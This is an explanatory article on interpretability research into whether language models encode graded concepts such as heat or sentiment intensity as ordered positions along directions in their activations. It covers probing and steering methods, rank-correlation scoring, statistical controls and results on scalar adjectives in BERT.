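# Graded and ordinal concepts as positions along directions in language model representations

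## What it means for a scale to lie along a direction

Many concepts come in degrees. Soup can be warm, hot or scorching; a film can be good or superb; a train can run late rarely or always. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, learns such words from ordinary text, where they appear in no particular order and mostly without measurements. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have asked whether a model nonetheless stores scales like these as positions along a straight line in its internal state.

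The question falls under the linear representation hypothesis, a broader conjecture that networks represent properties of their input as directions in a space of numbers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) traced the phrase to 1976, when cognitive scientists used it for the idea that people hold numerical samples along an imaginary number line. Its current use began with a 2022 article on neural networks, and the number of new papers using the phrase each year rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025. The best-known formal definitions in this newer work deal with concepts that have two values, such as male and female, so the 1976 sense is closer to a scale such as warm, hot and scorching.

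### Activations, directions and positions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Braun (2026) describes how they work in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. A stack of layers then updates each list, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens, and a final step turns the result into probabilities for the next token. The list that each layer reads from and adds to is called the token's residual stream. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. In Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta, an activation has 5,120 numbers, so it is a point in a 5,120-dimensional space.

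Three numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose that at some layer a model holds these (invented) activations:

- warm = (1, 1, 2)
- hot = (2, 2, −1)
- scorching = (3, 4, 1)

A direction is a vector of length 1, meant to stand for one property. For example, d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) could be a candidate for heat. A word's position along d is the dot product of its vector with d, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The vector for "warm" is (1, 1, 2), so its position is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1.4. "Hot" is at 2.8 and "scorching" is at 5.0.

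Every activation is the sum of a part along the direction and a remainder perpendicular to it. Braun writes this as z = z⊥ + αf̂, where α is the position and f̂ is the direction. For "warm", the part along d is (0.84, 1.12, 0) and the remainder is (0.16, −0.12, 2). The remainder holds whatever else the model encodes about the word, for example that it is an adjective or that the sentence is about soup, and the position leaves all of this out. The sign of d is also a convention, since reversing it orders the same three words by coolness.

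It is less clear what a position along a direction measures than how to compute it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as how salient a feature is in the input, and *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the hypothesis as a projection that rises or falls steadily with the "presence" of a property. Salience and presence are not quite the same as degree. For example, "scorching" means a greater degree of heat than "hot", but "hot" is the most ordinary word for heat, so a direction that tracked how plainly a text is about heat might well place "hot" higher.

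### Separation, order, spacing and use

To say that a model represents heat linearly can mean at least four things, each asking more of the evidence than the one before:

1. Separation: positions along the direction tell the extremes apart.
2. Order: the items between the extremes fall in the right sequence.
3. Spacing: the gaps between positions match the sizes of the differences.
4. Use: the model draws on the position when it produces its output.

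Any two different activations can be separated along the direction from one to the other. Suppose that in another layer warm is (1, 0, 2), hot is (0, 3, 1) and scorching is (4, 0, 2). The direction from warm to scorching is (1, 0, 0), which puts warm at position 1 and scorching at position 4. A cut-off at 2 separates these two words, but hot is at position 0, below warm. Someone who tested only warm and scorching would wrongly conclude that the heat scale lies along this direction.

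The standard definitions do not rule this out, because they include no middle items. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) bases its definition on counterfactual pairs, two cases that differ in a single concept. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) treats a concept as a variable that is either 0 or 1, and a model encodes it linearly if switching it from 0 to 1 always moves the vector in the same direction, by any distance. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) even lists as a challenge that "a linear direction can only encode a binary concept". That is a fair worry for mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, which have no natural order. Degrees of heat do have one, so a single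 line could hold them all, but whether it does is an empirical question.

The expected order can also be easy to find if the experimenter picks the direction after seeing the words. For almost any five activations in a space of 5,120 dimensions, every possible order, including alphabetical, appears along some direction. The order therefore counts as evidence only for items that were not used to choose the direction.

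In the first example, the gap from "warm" to "hot" is 1.4 and the gap from "hot" to "scorching" is 2.2. The larger gap does not necessarily mean that the model represents a larger difference in heat, because a system can preserve the order of a scale without preserving its spacing. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) documents this for outputs, though not for activations. Its experiment gave a model instructions containing ten intensity words and recorded the number the model chose in response. With no further context, the ten words produced only five distinct median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all yielded 0.50 in every one of 30 runs, while "drastically" and "dramatically" both yielded 0.70. The rank correlation between the expected and actual order, which can range from −1 to 1, was still 0.845, although "moderately" was out of place.

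There is also a geometrical reason to distrust gaps. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask which facts about a representation survive a change of coordinates. Stretching or shearing the space keeps points on a common line but alters angles and lengths. Rotation with uniform rescaling also keeps angles, and only rotations, reflections and shifts keep distances. A change of coordinates can alter the order of points along a direction as well as their spacing. If we use the difference between scorching and warm, (2, 3, −1), as the direction for the first three activations, warm, hot and scorching come out in order. If we then triple the third coordinate of every vector and recompute the difference as (2, 3, −3), the dot products become −13 for warm, 19 for hot and 9 for scorching, which places hot above scorching.

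A probe, which is a simple and usually linear model trained to predict a property from activations, behaves differently because its weights can change to compensate for the stretch, leaving every score the same. Yao and colleagues therefore treat a probe and a displacement (the difference between two activations) as different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The freedom to change coordinates varies between parts of a model. They show that certain stretches inside the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, leave the model's behavior unchanged, so angles and lengths measured there give no information about the model itself. Those stretches do not affect the residual stream.

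Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. By their definition, a feature is linearly represented if, for some weights W and offset b, Wx + b predicts it from the activation x with an average error below a stated tolerance. The model uses the representation if changing x in a specified way changes the output correspondingly. They stress that each claim holds only for a given model, layer, feature and set of inputs. The choice of feature can matter greatly. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white stones were 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent.

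A model can represent a feature that its output does not reflect. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) describes models whose activations reveal how strong the evidence for a medical claim is, although the grades they state do not. The experimenters steered six of the models by adding multiples of the "grade direction" to the residual stream during generation, and compared the effect on stated certainty with that of random directions. They drew no causal conclusion. A model could also use a position along a direction even if the gaps between grades were badly distorted, provided the order was roughly right.

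### Linear and monotonic representation

The definitions that come closest to fitting scales are those of Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, who worked with quantities such as years of birth. Write xᵢ for the activation of item i and qᵢ for its quantity. A model represents the property linearly if there is one vector u such that, for every pair of items with different quantities,

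xᵢ − xⱼ = αᵢⱼu, with αᵢⱼ > 0.

The positive multiples of u form the cone of u, so the condition is that every difference lies in that cone. A monotonic representation must also keep the order. For any three items with qₕ > qᵢ > qⱼ, the coefficients must satisfy αₕⱼ > αᵢⱼ. This means that, measured from the same low item, the item with more of the property is further along u.

Taken literally, the linear condition cannot hold for both orderings of a pair, because if xᵢ − xⱼ is a positive multiple of u, then xⱼ − xᵢ is a negative one and falls outside the cone. The obvious fix is to read every pair as larger minus smaller. The order then follows, since the step from j to h is the step from j to i plus the step from i to h, and both are positive. For example, if warm, hot and scorching have positions 1.4, 2.8 and 5.0, the coefficient from warm to scorching is 3.6, which has to exceed the 1.4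 from warm to hot. Heinzerling and Inui present order as an added constraint, and stating it separately is useful, but on this reading it adds nothing to the exact definition.

Real activations will not meet the exact definition, because it requires whole differences between words to be multiples of one vector, and two words nearly always differ in something besides degree. In the invented example, hot minus warm is (1, 1, −3) and scorching minus hot is (1, 2, 2). These are not multiples of any one vector, although the positions along d are in perfect order. Experimenters therefore check only whether position along a direction always rises, or always falls, as the property rises. Heinzerling and Inui tested whether larger edits along a direction made a model state larger quantities.

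### Ordinal, interval and cyclic scales

Whether positions along a line should preserve only order or also spacing depends on the scale. On an ordinal scale only the order has meaning, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 50 are equally good labels for warm, hot and scorching. On an interval scale the gaps also have meaning. From 10 to 20 to 40 degrees Celsius, the second step is twice the size of the first, and it still is in Fahrenheit (50, 68, 104). Years of birth are an interval scale, and a researcher can compare positions with the calendar directly. Adjectives have no such standard measure, so any claim about their spacing has to rely on another source, perhaps people's ratings. An ordinal scale need not follow a straight line; Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined cases where it follows a curve.

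Cyclic scales return to their starting point, so no single direction can represent them fully. Suppose the twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each month's position is measured along the axis through January. January is at 1, February at 0.87, March at 0.5, and so on down to July at −1. The values then rise again, and December is at 0.87, the same as February. Two directions together distinguish all twelve months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind and changed a model's output predictably by moving its activations around them. Longitude is a milder case. A single line keeps neighboring longitudes together except at the 180° meridian, where 179° east and 179° west are close on the globe but at opposite ends of the line.

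Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, compared different kinds of scale in one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between an item's rank and its position along one of the main axes of variation was about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9 and 0.41 for the months, with size adjectives in between. Singh attributes the months' lower correlation to the calendar being a loop. That is plausible, but Singh gave the model each name without a surrounding sentence, so the other meanings of "March" and "May" could also have blurred the order. The comparison is correlational and does not test whether the model uses these positions.

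### Polarity and intensity

Some scales run in two directions from a neutral middle. Polarity is the side of neutral an item falls on, and intensity is its distance from neutral. Suppose that good has position +1 on a sentiment axis, awesome +3, bad −1 and horrible −3. These positions order the words correctly from worst to best. Can we also read intensity off this axis?

A linear reading of a position p has the form wp + b, where w and b are fixed numbers. To rank awesome above good it needs 3w + b > w + b, so w must be positive. Ranking horrible above bad requires −3w + b > −w + b, which makes w negative. No w satisfies both, and b drops out of the comparison altogether. The absolute value of p would do the job, but it has a bend at zero and so is not a linear reading. Intensity needs a direction of its own:

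| Word | Position on the polarity axis | Position on an intensity axis |
|---|---|---|
| awesome | +3 | 3 |
| good | +1 | 1 |
| bad | −1 | 1 |
| horrible | −3 | 3 |

A model could come to have separate directions for polarity and intensity in more than one way. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that the word "linear" had been used for two different ideas. One is that a feature takes up one dimension, and the other is that it behaves linearly, so that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction and features combine by addition. Suppose praise and blame each have a direction that behaves linearly, at right angles to one another, with good at (1, 0), awesome at (3, 0), bad at (0, 1) and horrible at (0, 3). Polarity is then the first number minus the second, and intensity is their sum. Alternatively, the model might represent only polarity at one layer,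 then use its non-linear parts to compute the absolute value and write it into the residual stream for later layers. So a model with no intensity direction at one layer may still have access to intensity.

Experimenters can misinterpret a direction if they test only a half-scale, the part of a scale on one side of neutral. Polarity and intensity give the same values for "good" and "awesome", so a probe trained on those words alone may have learned either. Testing it on "bad" and "horrible" would show which. "Warm", "hot" and "scorching" also form a half-scale, so even a direction that orders them perfectly could represent either heat or extremity of temperature. Adding "freezing" would help distinguish the two, because it should be at the opposite end from "scorching" on a heat direction but next to it on an extremity direction.

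## How an ordered direction is found and tested

A candidate heat direction can come from two words, a table of ratings or the model's own output. The source affects how much evidence an ordering of items along the direction provides. In the formulas below, xᵢ is the activation of item i, yᵢ is its grade (such as people's rating of how hot a word is) and a bar marks an average. The experimenter rescales the vector from each formula to length 1.

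### Subtracting one word or group from another

The simplest method subtracts a mild word from an extreme one:

d = x_extreme − x_mild

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, applied this to the language model BERT. They reasoned that subtracting the vector for "pretty" from the vector for "gorgeous" would cancel the shared idea of beauty and leave intensity. They put every word of a scale into the same ten sentences and averaged the differences over sentences and scales. They then ranked new words by the cosine (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) between each word's vector and this average.

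Subtraction also keeps every other difference between the two words. In the data, the mildest word was more common than the most extreme one in 75 percent of scales and had more dictionary senses in 67 percent. The resulting direction could therefore partly reflect how rare a word is.

When a direction is made by subtracting one word's activation from another's, those two words automatically fall in the right order along it, and in a large space almost any other word falls between them. Suppose activations were pure noise, each consisting of 1,536 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Along the unscaled difference between two of them, the first would lie near +1,536, the second near −1,536, and a third usually within about 110 of zero. Finding "hot" between "warm" and "scorching" along scorching minus warm is therefore very weak evidence of an ordered direction. Garí Soler and Apidianaki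 avoided this problem by building the direction from one dataset and testing it on another, after dropping any scale whose end words appeared in both.

Averaging over many words removes some of their peculiarities. The difference of class means is

d = x̄_positive − x̄_negative,

which Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, computed from positive and negative adjectives in film reviews. Any property that differs on average between the groups remains in d. Grades within a group have no effect on the formula, since "good" and "awesome" both count simply as positive. The method therefore looks for polarity, and a researcher who wants intensity has to contrast strong words of both polarities with weak words of both.

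### Using variance or ratings

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without using the items' grades. Its first component is the unit vector u that maximizes Σ(u·(xᵢ − x̄))², the spread of the items' positions along u. If the items fall in order along this component, that order does not come from fitting to the grades. But the items may vary most in a property other than degree. In Singh's test on digits, "0" lay so far from the others on the first component that the order of the rest appeared on the second. A researcher who looks through several components for an ordered one is using the grades to choose it.

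Ridge regression predicts the grades directly. It picks weights w and an offset b to minimize

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* obtained its grade direction this way. Ridge regression takes the gaps between grades literally, so labels of 1, 2 and 3 assume that hot exceeds warm by as much as scorching exceeds hot.

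The weights of an accurate probe can also differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation, which can make them a poor choice for steering. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, where the first is heat plus formality and the second is formality alone. The weights (1, −1) recover heat perfectly. But a hotter word of equal formality differs only in the first number, so heat changes the activation along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the activation would raise heat by 2 and also lower formality by 1.

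Partial least squares (PLS) looks for directions whose positions vary together with the grades. Its first component is proportional to

Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(xᵢ − x̄).

With only two grades, the first PLS component is again the difference of class means, apart from its length. If warm, hot and scorching are graded 1, 2 and 3, it is the scorching mean minus the warm mean, and "hot" contributes nothing. Each later component repeats the calculation on what the earlier ones left unexplained. Heinzerling and Inui preferred PLS to PCA because PLS can use the quantities in a model's answers. Accurate prediction from seven components locates the property only within a seven-dimensional subspace, which is a weaker finding than locating it along a line.

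Restricting the number of components helps when data are scarce. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), partial least squares with three components outperformed logistic regression (a linear classifier) on the full activations when there were 200 or fewer examples, but did worse with 500 or more.

### Training a direction on the output

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which picks a direction by its effect on the model's output. It relies on patching. The experimenter runs the model on input A, notes the position p_A, then runs it on input B and replaces B's position with A's:

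x_B′ = x_B + (p_A − p_B)d

The patch leaves the part of B's activation perpendicular to d unchanged, and the model then finishes its run. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts d by gradient descent until the patched runs produce the intended outputs. Tigges and colleagues trained d so that the model would favor a positive or negative next word depending on which review the patched position came from. Geiger and colleagues' original version learns a rotation of the whole space, so it can look for several variables at once. They measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that have the predicted effect.

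If the training pairs are all clearly positive or clearly negative, DAS does not constrain where "decent" falls along the direction. DAS can also exploit structure that the model never learned. When Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance, it had no success in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

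Different methods can find nearly the same direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine of 0.99 between the difference of means and the weights of a logistic regression, and of 0.87 between the difference of means and DAS. A random direction had a cosine of at most 0.024 with any learned direction. This is good evidence that the methods found the same contrast between positive and negative sentiment, but it isn't evidence about the order in between, because all of them used the two extremes.

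### Scoring an order

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a direction puts in the right order. Kendall's tau is the number of correct pairs minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total, so without ties it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. Spearman's rho compares ranks. If δᵢ is the difference between an item's true rank and its rank along the direction, and there are n items without ties,

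ρ = 1 − 6Σδᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Because rho squares the differences, a single badly misplaced word costs more than it does in tau. Take lukewarm, warm, hot, scalding, scorching as the true order:

| Order along the direction | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| lukewarm, hot, warm, scalding, scorching | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| scorching, lukewarm, warm, hot, scalding | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

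Ties complicate testing because people may rate two words as equally intense, but two positions along a direction almost never coincide exactly. One of the three datasets that Garí Soler and Apidianaki used had ties in 44 percent of its scales, and they suspected that this lowered their scores. When they counted very close positions as ties, pairwise accuracy fell slightly overall, and the correlations rose slightly on the two datasets with ties.

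When grades are real quantities, researchers often report R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse is negative. R² is sensitive to spacing, but it can be a terrible guide to order. Suppose five towns have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 thousand inhabitants and a probe predicts 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100. R² is 0.997 because the probe gets the one large town right, while rho is exactly 0. Anyone who claims order should report a rank score as well.

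### Chance, overfitting and selection

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, imagined a judge who ranks n paintings by a weighted average of d numerical attributes, and counted the rankings that some choice of weights could produce. The count applies to points in general position, which means no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. If Q(n, d) is the number of possible rankings, then

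Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n·Q(n, d − 1),

starting from two rankings for two points or for one dimension. For eight words this gives 56 rankings in two dimensions and 646 in three, out of 8! = 40,320. From seven dimensions upward, every ranking is possible. In general, n points need only n − 1 dimensions.

In a 1,536-dimensional space, a linear probe with little or no penalty can match any ratings of eight adjectives exactly, because it has 1,536 weights and an offset to fit only eight values. Its R² on those words is 1 whatever the model has learned. The space therefore has a direction for every ranking of the eight adjectives, and only held-out items (those not used to choose the direction) count as evidence. Testing the same words in new sentences is not enough, because a probe could have memorized a grade for each word.

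Held-out scales are often short, so a direction can also order one correctly by chance. If a direction has nothing to do with heat, all n! orders of n words are equally likely. Two of them are correct if the researcher accepts either orientation, so the probability of a correct order is 2/n!, which is one in three for three words, one in 12 for four and one in 60 for five. These probabilities halve if earlier data have already fixed which end is hot. A single correctly ordered triple is therefore weak evidence, but one direction that orders dozens of triples the same way round would be hard to explain by chance.

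Choosing the best of several components makes a correct ordering more likely to arise by chance. With three unrelated components, at least one orders three words correctly 70 percent of the time (1 − (2/3)³). For five words the figure is 5 percent, but three components in each of 28 layers make 84 attempts, and if these were independent, at least one would succeed 76 percent of the time. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, though still hard to ignore. Singh reported the best of the top three components at each depth. For twelve items in random order, the largest of three correlations with the correct order averages about 0.4 in absolute value. Singh found 0.41 for the months, so that figure alone gives little reason to think they lie in order.

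*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that predicted whether medical answers were correct. Their score was AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one. With shuffled training labels, the probes averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the chance value of 0.5, but the best layer in each test averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.622 in one. With real labels the scores were 0.71 to 0.77, so the finding holds. A real-label score of 0.6 picked from the best layer would have been weak evidence, because shuffled labels can also produce a score that high.

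Choosing the layer on one set of items and reporting the score on another keeps the choice from inflating the score. The clinical evidence study did this with separate validation and test sets. When there are too few items for that, nested cross-validation chooses the layer again within each training portion and computes the score on the portion left out. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* used nested cross-validation and found that its ordinary scores were at most 0.010 too high. Garí Soler and Apidianaki reported the best layer's score for many of their results, as did Tigges and colleagues, so those scores are probably somewhat too high.

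### Controls

The most common control shuffles the grades in the training data, refits the probe the same way and tests it against the true grades. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describe it. If the shuffled probe does as well as the real one, the real probe's score comes from the fitting procedure or the mix of labels. But a real probe that relies on word frequency will also beat its shuffled version, because shuffling also breaks the link between the grades and frequency.

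Hewitt and Liang introduced a stricter variant in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could score well only by memorizing the labels. A probe's selectivity is its performance on the real task minus its performance on this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnaturally easy, since a memorizer's best strategy for new words is to guess the most frequent label. The control is most useful when the same adjectives occur in training and test. On unseen adjectives, a probe can only score at chance, because their random labels are unrelated to the training data.

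Comparisons with randomized versions need enough repetitions to give a probability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes applying the same method to many randomized models and computing

p = (1 + number of random scores at least as good) / (1 + number of random scores).

If none of 99 randomized models matches the real one, the p-value is 0.01. The p-value for shuffled grades is calculated the same way, but a single three-word scale has only six possible orders, too few to give a convincingly low p-value.

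For adjectives, word frequency is probably the most important rival explanation. Ranking words by rarity alone put 75 percent of pairs in the right order on one of Garí Soler and Apidianaki's datasets, so a direction has to beat 75 percent there rather than the 50 percent expected by chance. A stricter test removes the rival property first. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) predicts the activations from format features such as the number of answer options, subtracts the prediction and probes what remains. Doing the same with word frequency could reveal that an intensity direction is spurious, but it could also erase part of a genuine one, because extreme words are rarer.

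Shuffling labels within groups avoids that problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Because success rates varied with position, its control shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, so position could not explain any remaining advantage of the real probes. Similarly, an adjective study could shuffle grades only among words of similar frequency.

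### Interventions

Held-out probing can support separation, order and, given independent measurements, spacing. To show use, an experimenter has to intervene on the activation.

Ablation removes the differences between items along d, usually by setting every item's position to zero or to the average. If the model can then no longer tell mild words from extreme ones, it was using something along d. This does not show that it used the order, because a model that only distinguished "extreme" from "not extreme" would also lose this ability. If the model keeps the ability, it may still use d when d is intact, since other components sometimes compensate for an ablation.

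Directional patching, the operation inside DAS, can test order if the donors include intermediate items. In the previous section's invented example, warm is at 1.4, hot at 2.8 and scorching at 5.0. Patching scorching's position into the activation for warm adds 3.6d and turns (1, 1, 2) into (3.16, 3.88, 2). Patching in hot's position adds only 1.4d. If the model uses the order, its output should move less with hot than with scorching. The test can provide evidence about spacing only if the output is itself a measurement, such as a temperature in degrees.

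A perfectly graded response to patching can wrongly suggest that the model uses a concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can work through a pathway that is normally inactive. In a simple example, each activation has two numbers. The first tracks heat, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output, but it is zero for every word. Warm is (1, 0), hot is (3, 0) and scorching is (5, 0), so the three words are in order along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). Patching hot's position along this direction into warm gives (2, 1), and patching scorching's position gives (3, 2). The second number rises from 0 to 1 to 2, and the output rises with it, although the model never uses heat on these inputs. Patching each component separately would reveal the problem, because neither patch would change the output. Later layers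 ignore the first number, and the second is zero for every word.

Makelov and colleagues expect this problem in the hidden layers of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, where many directions have no effect on later computation. They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) covers the wider problem of interventions that produce activations unlike the model's natural ones. The point (2, 1) in this example is one such activation.

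Steering adds αd to the activation, where d is the direction and α is the strength. Heinzerling and Inui took 80 values of α across the range of positions in their training data and computed Spearman's rho between α and the number the model stated. This tests whether the output follows the order of positions, but not whether the model places real items in that order. A claim that the model uses an ordered scale needs both steering and correct ordering of held-out items, along the same direction. The strength also has to stay moderate. Tigges and colleagues were wary of pushing activations outside their normal range, where the response may level off or become nonsensical.

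Random directions are a fair comparison for steering if α is the same, but a much weaker one for patching. The size of a patch is the difference between two activations' positions along the direction. For a random direction in 1,536 dimensions, this is typically about 1/39 of the distance between the activations, so a random patch changes very little and is almost certain to fail. A better comparison is a direction along which the words differ just as much but for another reason, such as frequency.

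Heinzerling and Inui also checked for side effects by asking about other properties after the same edit. Their birth-year edits also changed the stated death years, which could mean that the direction represents dates or numbers in general. The shift could also be a sensible inference, since someone born later will usually die later.

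## Scalar adjectives: warm, hot, scorching

Computational linguists were trying to rank adjectives by strength long before transformers. Many relied on phrases like "good but not great", which suggests that "great" is the stronger word, and used programs to count such phrases in large bodies of text. *Learning scalar adjective intensity from paraphrases* (Cocos, Wharton and colleagues, 2018) drew similar evidence from paraphrases. If "really hot" means the same as "scalding", then "scalding" is probably stronger than "hot".

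Kim and de Marneffe had already taken a geometric approach in 2013. Using word2vec, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, they found that the midpoint between "furious" and "happy" lay close to "unhappy". This result would follow if "unhappy" sat midway along a line from "happy" to "furious", but they examined only a small set of word pairs. In 2020, Garí Soler and Apidianaki ran a much larger test on BERT, a Google transformer trained to fill in hidden words.

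### Half-scales and shared sentences

The correct orders came from three datasets of half-scales. For DeMelo, two native speakers of English judged the order of words from WordNet, a dictionary database. Crowd workers ordered the words in the other two, Crowd (made by Cocos and colleagues) and Wilkinson.

| Dataset | Half-scales | Word pairs | Half-scales with ties | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
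| DeMelo | 87 | 548 | 44% | soft, quiet, inaudible, silent |
| Crowd | 79 | 330 | 30% | fine, remarkable, spectacular |
| Wilkinson | 21 | 61 | 0% | dumb, stupid, idiotic |

Garí Soler and Apidianaki used the same ten sentences for every word of a half-scale. They first dropped sentences in which swapping one word for another would make nonsense, such as "Viruses and other deceptive software", where "false" cannot replace "deceptive". From the rest, they kept the ten in which all the words fitted about equally well, according to a separate model. Random sentences later worked nearly as well.

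### Similarity to the strongest word

Their first method ranked words by their similarity to the strongest word on the same half-scale. If "beautiful" had a higher cosine similarity with "gorgeous" than "pretty" did, "beautiful" counted as stronger. Pairwise accuracy was 0.591 on DeMelo, 0.646 on Crowd and 0.913 on Wilkinson. Ranking rarer words as stronger gave 0.571, 0.608 and 0.739 on the same datasets.

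The method improves on rarity by only two to four points on the two larger datasets. Wilkinson's high figure comes from just 23 pairs, the number left after removing the strongest word of each half-scale, of which the method got 21 right. The cosine with "gorgeous" also reflects other similarities to that word, such as a connection with beauty. And the experimenter has to know in advance which word is strongest.

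### The intensity vector

The second method, described in the previous section, subtracts the mild word's vector from the extreme word's and averages the differences across pairs. Garí Soler and Apidianaki called this average an intensity vector and ranked words by their cosine similarity to it. They compared this ranking with rankings by the same method in word2vec, by rarity, and by the number of senses a word has in WordNet (fewer senses counted as stronger). Each cell below gives pairwise accuracy, then Spearman's rho. The vectors tested on DeMelo were built from Crowd, and those tested on the other two datasets were built from DeMelo.

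| Ranking by | DeMelo | Crowd | Wilkinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity vector, BERT | 0.646 / 0.509 | 0.739 / 0.753 | 0.918 / 0.839 |
| Intensity vector, word2vec | 0.633 / 0.444 | 0.657 / 0.543 | 0.787 / 0.663 |
| Word frequency | 0.575 / 0.283 | 0.606 / 0.452 | 0.754 / 0.517 |
| Number of senses | 0.493 / 0.165 | 0.658 / 0.595 | 0.721 / 0.575 |

BERT's vector scores highest in every column, but its margin varies widely. On Wilkinson it ordered 56 of the 61 pairs correctly, compared with 48 for word2vec and 46 for frequency. On DeMelo it led word2vec by 1.3 points, or about seven pairs out of 548. That lead is hard to trust because the BERT score is the best of twelve layers, while there was only one word2vec score. The best layer also differed for each dataset, so the three BERT scores come from three different directions.

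The ties in DeMelo and Crowd make the absolute scores harder to interpret. The method gets nearly every tied pair wrong, so it can't reach perfect accuracy on those datasets, and random guessing would score below 0.5. An earlier method by Cocos and colleagues, which used paraphrases, revealing phrases and a sentiment lexicon, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.633 on DeMelo, compared with 0.431 for BERT's vector. Counting phrases had an advantage there because the dataset's creators had used such phrases to assemble it. BERT's vector did better on the other two datasets.

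Ranking words by their cosine with an intensity vector can give a different order from ranking them by position along it, because cosine measures only angle. Suppose the intensity vector is (1, 0), "warm" is (1, 1) and "hot" is (3, 6). "Hot" is further along the vector, at 3 compared with 1 for "warm", but its cosine is lower, at 0.45 compared with 0.71, so a ranking by cosine would put "warm" above "hot". Garí Soler and Apidianaki also tried dot products and found the results "highly similar", so the choice of cosine probably doesn't explain their scores, though they gave no figures.

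### One pair of words

A vector from a single pair of words worked about as well as one from a whole dataset. "Awesome" minus "good" had an accuracy of 0.653 on DeMelo and 0.709 on Crowd. "Horrible" minus "bad" did worse, at 0.611 and 0.648. In word2vec, the negative pair did better, with 0.613 and 0.661 compared to 0.602 and 0.624 for the positive pair.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki considered two explanations for the gap in BERT. One was that the datasets might contain more positive words than negative ones. Among the adjectives that two sentiment lexicons covered, 61 percent were positive in Crowd but only 51 percent in DeMelo. The other was that BERT learns better vectors for common words. In Google's counts, "good" appears 276 million times and "bad" 65 million, while "awesome" appears 10 million times and "horrible" 4 million. They acknowledged that neither explains why word2vec showed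 the opposite gap.

The same counts also fit a less favorable explanation, that the vector may partly track how rare a word is. "Good" is about 28 times as common as "awesome", while "bad" is only 16 times as common as "horrible", so the positive pair also differs more in rarity.

Using more pairs did not always improve the score. A vector built from Wilkinson's half-scales scored 0.584 on DeMelo, slightly below its word2vec counterpart and barely above the frequency baseline.

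### Intensity or polarity?

DeMelo can help separate intensity from polarity because it has about as many positive words as negative ones. If BERT had only a polarity axis, like the one in the first section, the vector for "awesome" minus "good" would point towards the positive end. This vector would order the positive half-scales correctly and the negative ones backwards, ranking "horrible" below "bad", so overall accuracy would be near 0.5. The observed accuracy is 0.653, which means that something other than polarity contributes.

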